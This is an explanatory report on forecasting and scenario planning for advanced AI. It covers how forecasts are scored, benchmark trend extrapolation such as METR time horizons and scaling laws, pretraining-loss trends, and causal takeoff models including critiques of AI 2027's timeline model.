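# Forecasting models and scenario planning for advanced AI, and what happens when institutions rely on them

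## What forecasts and scenarios are, and how to tell whether they are any good

Forecasting and scenario planning are the two main ways people prepare for advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or outdo skilled humans across most intellectual work. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, or when it will happen. A scenario planner describes several futures in some detail and asks how a policy or an investment would fare in each. Governments use both methods to write laws and plan public services. Companies and investors use them to decide whether to pay for data centres and power supplies that take years to build.

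Two documents from 2026 show the difference between a forecast and a scenario. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. On 15 June, the UK Government Office for Science had published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five scenarios for the world in 2030. In one of them, "Take-Off", leading AI systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards, which is close to the arrival of TED-AI. The officials ruled likelihoods outside the scope of the work and gave no odds for any of the five scenarios.

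The November number is a forecast, meaning a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can later check against events. It applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do so, nobody can score the forecast.

A projection commits its maker to less than a forecast does, because it is only what follows from a model if stated assumptions hold. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, worked through a simple projection for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. They assumed that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1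 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Those inputs were Kokotajlo's own best guesses, but after weighing other methods and evidence, he gave a forecast with a median of November 2027, half a year earlier. The median is the date that the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive before or after.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually one of a set and usually without a probability. The British officials built their five scenarios by combining six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and global cooperation. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and the economic gains are minimal. In "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does and displaces a large share of office workers by 2030. The officials left out any response by the UK government so that departments could test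 their own policies against each future. Foresight is the name for this kind of organised work, in which an institution explores possible futures and prepares for them.

One reason to leave the odds out is that the real future may mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, and five percentages adding up to 100 make sense only for outcomes that exclude each other. The document still contains forecasts. The officials expect capabilities to keep rising and the market for the most advanced systems to stay highly concentrated. Their choice of scenarios also shows what they think deserves preparation. Take-Off starts in 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds to something very similar before 2028. A department that tests its plans only against the five scenarios as written will not have tested them against a take-off that early.

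The Government Office for Science justifies scenarios as a way to cope with deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Under ordinary risk, people know the possible outcomes and can calculate the odds, as a motor insurer does from past claims. The Office adds that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. This is slightly overstated, because forecasters do revise their estimates in response to data on AI. In early November, the research group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Within days, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027. Lifland's median estimate had previously been around 2030.

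But the same news did not persuade everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), welcomed the direction of the update but still put the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at under 50%. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders could not settle the disagreement by checking that evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe a general pattern in which people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

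### Scoring a forecast

A single probability is hard to prove wrong, since an event given a 35% chance will sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely come true.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

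For a date or a quantity, forecasters often give an 80% interval: a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer, with a 10% chance left over on each side. The three authors of the August update gave these for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

- Kokotajlo: January 2027 to April 2030
- Halstead: January 2027 to January 2050
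- Lifland: June 2027 to October 2070

The three intervals begin within five months of one another but end as much as forty years apart, so these colleagues agreed on how soon the milestone could come but not on how late. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true answer eight times in ten. If they always contain it, they are too wide. Lifland's interval is the most likely of the three to contain the true date, but it also gives a planner the least information.

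Calibration alone is therefore not enough. In a place where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The score named after Brier rewards both calibration and the ability to tell one occasion from another. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

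Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is each stated probability and o is each outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The 90% forecast is therefore 0.15 better when the event happens and 0.45 worse when it doesn't, so saying 90% beats saying 60% on average only if the event's real chance is above 75%. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

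Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, and the algebra delivers it. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The part q(1 − q) is out of the forecaster's hands, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Honesty is the best strategy. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, and his figures are double the modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. Saying "30%" on all ten occasions would have scored 0.42.)

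Readers will learn little from the TED-AI forecast when it comes due. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, a forecast of 35% scores 0.42 and one of 65% scores 0.12; if it does not, the scores swap. An earlier forecast from the same group is more informative. In August the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI had reached that speedup. If they are right, the August forecast scores above 0.92, close to the worst possible. One such miss does not show poor calibration, because events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but the group took it as a sign that something in the model was wrong and looked for the fault. The outcome is also an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a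 total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Forecasts about the largest questions in AI have hardly any track record to score, and scenarios never produce one. Planners have to judge scenarios by other criteria, such as whether each story is internally consistent, whether the set as a whole challenges their assumptions, and whether using it improves their decisions.

### What "arrival" means

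Nobody can score a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive without first defining arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and societal change. The capability exists when some system can do the work, probably while it is still inside the company that built it. Deployment happens when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal change begins when it affects productivity, employment, security or relations between states at scale. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

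People disagree about how far apart the three will fall. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

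Which event matters depends on the decision. An agency that guards against cyberattacks has to worry as soon as a dangerous capability exists. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch the labour market and usually has longer to react.

Definitions also vary within each stage. The table shows the TED-AI forecast alongside results from two surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a standing expert panel's spring 2026 answers on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

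| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| AGI | A system on the market beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
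| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |

The 69-year gap between the two 2023 medians is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The questionnaire excluded deployment as an explanation, since both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the 2116 figure as one that requires deployment.

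Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have considered adoption despite the instruction.

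Smaller changes of wording also mattered. Researchers who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed future years implied 34. The absolute dates are therefore rough. Shifts between surveys that use the same question are more informative, and between 2022 and 2023 the two medians moved earlier by 13 and 48 years.

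Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. The expert panel's AGI needs less ability than TED-AI, since it has to beat strong professionals and not the very best, but it must also meet conditions about price and availability. Those conditions could explain the gap on their own only if it took about twenty years to go from building such a system to selling it affordably. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, but most of it looks like real disagreement. The panel's forecast is also later than "2050" suggests, because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so someone who held both median answers would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

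### Where the two traditions come from

Scenario writing took shape in the 1950s at RAND, which advised the US Air Force. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, and borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. He had no series of past nuclear wars from which to calculate odds, and he wanted officials to think through events they preferred not to think about. Around 1970 Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business. His team described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 oil crisis, though how much Shell gained from this work is disputed. Wack cared more about changing how managers saw the present than about predicting the future correctly.

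RAND also produced the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. A later critique from RAND dates the method to the late 1940s. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* dates it to the late 1950s and credits Olaf Helmer, who co-founded that institute in 1968. One early product was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman reviewed RAND's 1964 forecasts and found that some overestimated change and others underestimated it. One panelist expected armies to lift enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity. The population forecast greatly underestimated growth, predicting 8 billion people by 2100, when the world already had 7.8 billion at the time Bauman wrote.

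Statistical forecasting is older, and much of its early development came from predicting the weather. Brier cites papers from as early as 1906 on attaching numerical weights to forecasts. Systematic scoring reached politics much later, in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political experts. He found that many did little better than simple rules of thumb. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency launched a forecasting tournament, and the team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used it to identify "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the superforecasters' edge lasted over several years of questions. But those questions were about geopolitics, and skill at them may not carry over to predicting the arrival of an unprecedented technology.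 According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

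## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

The simplest way to estimate future AI progress numerically is to measure past progress, draw a line through the measurements and extend it. The result is a projection, which becomes a forecast when somebody judges that the trend will continue.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster first chooses a measure, such as the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), and a scale. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line. A logit scale often works better for test scores, which cannot exceed 100%. It plots the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, and so stretches both ends of the range. The forecaster then fits a straight line, usually the one with the smallest total squared distance from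 the points, extends it to the date of interest and adds an interval to show the uncertainty.

The choice of scale can matter more than the data. Suppose AI scores 2% on a benchmark one year and 10% the next. A straight line on each scale passes exactly through both points, but the lines soon part:

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
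| Logarithmic | 2% | 10% | 50% | 250% (impossible) |
| Logit | 2% | 10% | 38% | 77% |

The uncertainty interval around an extrapolated trend is usually too narrow. The standard calculation accounts for the scatter of the points around the line, but not for the possibility that the trend isn't straight on the chosen scale.

### Scaling laws

The best-established straight lines in AI are scaling laws, fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to the computing power, data and parameters used in training. A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a better predictor has a lower loss. In 2022 researchers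 at DeepMind published what became the standard formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The researchers estimated the constants from hundreds of smaller training runs, and put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

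With those values, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the data penalty. Ten times the computing power, split optimally between parameters and data, shrinks the gap between the loss and the floor by about 30%. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, so if computing power grows at a steady rate, the formula implies that loss should fall by less each year.

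This lets a company predict loss before it pays for a large training run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the formula an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Planners mostly care about abilities, so forecasters also extrapolate direct measures of them.

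### Time horizons

The most famous of these measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR wanted a single measure for models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and modern coding systems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark covers that range, so METR combined three. The easiest consists of 66 single-step software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest consists of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

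METR timed skilled people on the tasks, ran each model on them, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR plotted h on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long.

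Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. A fivefold gap between 50% and 80% implies that k is about 0.86. If the same curve held at higher success rates, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. Nobody knows whether it does, and the AI critic Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

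The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* cites horizons, both at 50% success, of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about 39 minutes, which is too low by a factor of about 18.

The three-month figure depends on METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 hours to 66, which gives doubling times of 3.7 months at the low end and 2.3 at the high end. Even 5 hours is nearly eight times what the old seven-month trend implied, so METR's uncertainty about this one model is not enough to make the result fit that trend.

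The starting date matters more. Lee gives 4 minutes as the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a year before the British starting date. Both figures can be right if the best model of March 2024 did no better than GPT-4. In that case, the British calculation starts after a year without improvement, and starting it a year earlier lengthens the doubling time to 4.7 months. The table shows the doubling time for several periods, using Lee's figures for the first three, and extends each rate for two years from February 2026.

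| Window | Growth | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months | 170 hours |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 minutes to 12 hours | 4.7 months | 420 hours |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 minutes to 12 hours | 3.4 months | 1,700 hours |
| March 2024 to February 2026 (British figures) | 4 minutes to 12 hours | 3.1 months | 2,700 hours |

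A full-time worker puts in about 170 hours a month, so extrapolating the same chart to early 2028 gives AI that can handle either one-month or sixteen-month tasks, depending on the window of data used. A line fitted to every model in the window would be less sensitive to the endpoints than these two-point calculations, but the forecaster would still have to choose where the window starts.

Since then METR has estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, again with a warning about noise, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR can measure a model's horizon only if its test suite contains tasks that the model fails, and the best models now solve most of the hardest tasks, a problem benchmark designers call saturation. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two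 years of release. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Trend breaks

One answer to saturation is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores at once. If models X and Y took an easy test, and Y and Z took a hard one, X can be compared with Z through Y's results. The method assumes nothing about how capabilities grow over time, so any trend in the results comes from the scores. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November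 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

The index's best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which models learn from rewards for good answers.

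Trend breaks are easy to find by accident because a line with a bend has extra parameters, so it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. A commenter raised this objection under the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. A better test is whether the bent line also predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used this test to compare curves on four measures and found acceleration in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of work, which may be why progress there did not accelerate.

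Growth can also slow. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. The early part of an S-curve closely resembles an exponential, so the data available at the time could support either. Later measurements have not fit the S-curve. The best horizon rose by about 2 hours and 20 minutes between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and then by about nine hours in the following six months. Growth will presumably level off eventually, but much later than the curve implied.

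Most forecasters of the period underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the forecasts Todd published or submitted in 2025 and identifies two causes for those that were too low.

The first was hedging. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or whether progress would fall back to the older rate, and Todd often chose a number halfway between. The faster trend continued. In the time-horizon example, the old trend gave 39 minutes for February 2026 and the outcome was 12 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2 hours and 50 minutes, too low by a factor of four. If the old trend had held, the same midpoint would have been too high by a factor of four. Choosing the midpoint limits the largest possible error, but it hides the forecaster's two separate expectations. A planner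 would learn more from both trend lines, with a probability on each.

Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2% to 4% adds only two points, but it doubles the score. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, whereas a linear reading predicts 12%. The logit scale gives nearly the same answer as the logarithmic scale while scores are low. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

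### From the benchmark to real work

Even a trend line that predicts benchmark scores perfectly can mislead people who read it as a prediction about jobs. METR has listed the ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases much of its critique on that list. A computer scores every task, which rules out work that calls for judgment. None of the tasks involve dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few. METR also found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

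How well AI agents appear to perform depends partly on whether their work is scored automatically. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed code that recent AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of it, although all of it had passed the benchmark's tests.

Naam makes the most direct comparison, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons inferred from ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

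Much of that gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its testers were skilled but new to each task, whereas a company's staff know their own code. An expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster than the testers. Even after allowing for a full tenfold difference, the benchmark figures are about three or four times too long. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would only delay the trend by five doublings, or about 15 months at the recent pace.

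Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is growing. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. If that continues, benchmark trends overstate both the level of performance on real work and how fast it is improving, so a fixed correction won't make them accurate. But this is five months of data from one company, and its researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

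### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, a measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. It tested every model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

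The decline in pretraining loss has not been steady. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under the standard scaling formula, steady growth in computing power should have made the yearly drops smaller.

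The slow stretch before 2026 shows how much a single measure can miss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet the ECI rose faster during those years. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so its gains do not appear in the loss. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's own version of the ECI, in which GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 but capability scores of 127 and 149. By the five-point rule of thumb, that 22-point gap is more than four doublings of the time horizon. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the best models' overall trend.

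Loss is also hard to extrapolate from because nobody knows the floor E for OpenAI's code. Estimating roughly with the DeepMind exponents, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about three times the computing power if the floor were zero, about 19 times if it were 0.5, and about 3,500 times if it were 0.7. The measurement is also open to doubt, because the sample of code is small and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's suggestion, doubts it.

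If the break is real, it is still unclear whether the new slope will last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to AI automating the work, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests the more mundane explanation that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and collected two years of research gains at once. This fits the earlier history. Headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 a few months later reinforced the doubts.

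OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, its models would reach that range in five or six months at the rate of decline since February 2026, or in about three years at the rate before then. If gw is right, the fairest guide is probably the average rate since 2022, about 0.06 a year, which would get them there in a little over a year.

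Anthropic's recent speed-up has produced a similar dispute. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR attributed most of the doubling in the company's pace since October 2025 to AI doing AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* examines the ECI company by company and finds that the pace doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. In that case, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace without accelerating further. If METR is right, progress may keep accelerating as the AI improves, and linear extrapolations would again underestimate it.

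## Simulating AI progress with causal models

Causal models simulate what drives AI progress, such as researchers, chips and budgets. Forecasters use them to study what would happen if one of these changed, or if AI began to do AI research itself, which a trend line cannot show. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in some economic models many years of progress happen within months once AI agents automate AI research, though experts still disagree about this.

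Most of these models work in four steps:

1. The modeller estimates how fast the inputs will grow: spending, computing power, the number of researchers and the efficiency of algorithms. Computing power and algorithms are usually combined into effective compute, meaning training computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold.
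2. The modeller sets a threshold, the amount of effective compute at which AI reaches the milestone.
3. A feedback loop links the two. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the research, algorithms improve faster, and effective compute rises faster still.
4. Nobody knows the right values for any of this, so the modeller gives each uncertain number a range. A computer draws one value from every range, runs the simulation forward, records the date of the milestone and repeats the process thousands of times. If 1,500 runs out of 10,000 reach the milestone before 2028, the model gives it a 15% chance.

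That 15% looks like a measured frequency, but it only restates the modeller's beliefs about the inputs after the equations have combined them.

The feedback loop matters most for the later dates. A common way to write it, borrowed from the economics of growth, is:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller.

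Suppose doubling research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, while each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.3 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, as long as the one before. If each doubling instead makes the next one 1.7 times as hard, each takes 113% as long as the one before, and there is no explosion. The supply of chips is a further constraint, because a million AI researchers would still have to share the computers they run experiments on.

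### From brains to benchmarks

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when a company could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI of the time came close, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up and learn a profession, which gives 10^24 operations. Repeating evolution would take around 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain might need.

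Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when the largest training run would cross the threshold. The median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

Cotra badly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, although the brain comparison attracted most of the criticism. The forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, for language models, it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 500-fold over six years, compared with about fivefold if it halves every two and a half years.

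In Cotra's model, algorithms improved on a fixed schedule however capable AI became. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added feedback from AI capabilities to AI research in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson kept Cotra's threshold but modeled the economy as a collection of tasks that AI gradually takes over, starting with the easiest. Each automated task frees people for the remaining ones, including research on chips and algorithms, while the tasks AI cannot yet do limit overall progress. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave a 50% chance that it would be less than three years and a 25% chance that it would be less than one.

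Both models still needed a threshold that nobody could observe. By 2025 there were measurements of what AI could do, and Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used them in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon trend to the length the milestone required. The other estimated when AI would master a research engineering benchmark, then added time for each difference between the benchmark and the real job. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-authored the work, gave early dates significant probability, though less than the AI Futures team did.

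Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it was the most likely single year, although the simulations did not settle on it and the forecasters' medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median because the milestone could arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

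### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 the writer titotal took the model apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the shape of one curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a large share of the probability to a "superexponential" path, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for any number of doublings is:

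4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. Under ordinary exponential growth, reaching a one-month horizon takes about 42 months from a 15-minute horizon and nearly 15 years from a millionth of a second. On the superexponential curve, it takes 28 months and 44 months. An AI that could barely do anything would reach a one-month horizon only 16 months after one that could already do useful work. The assumed shape of the curve therefore determines the result, and the measurements that were supposed to ground the model hardly affect it.

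titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, that the model was sensitive to parameters the authors had simply guessed, and that the presentation suggested more rigour than the inputs could support. A simulation with thousands of runs cannot add information that its ranges lack.

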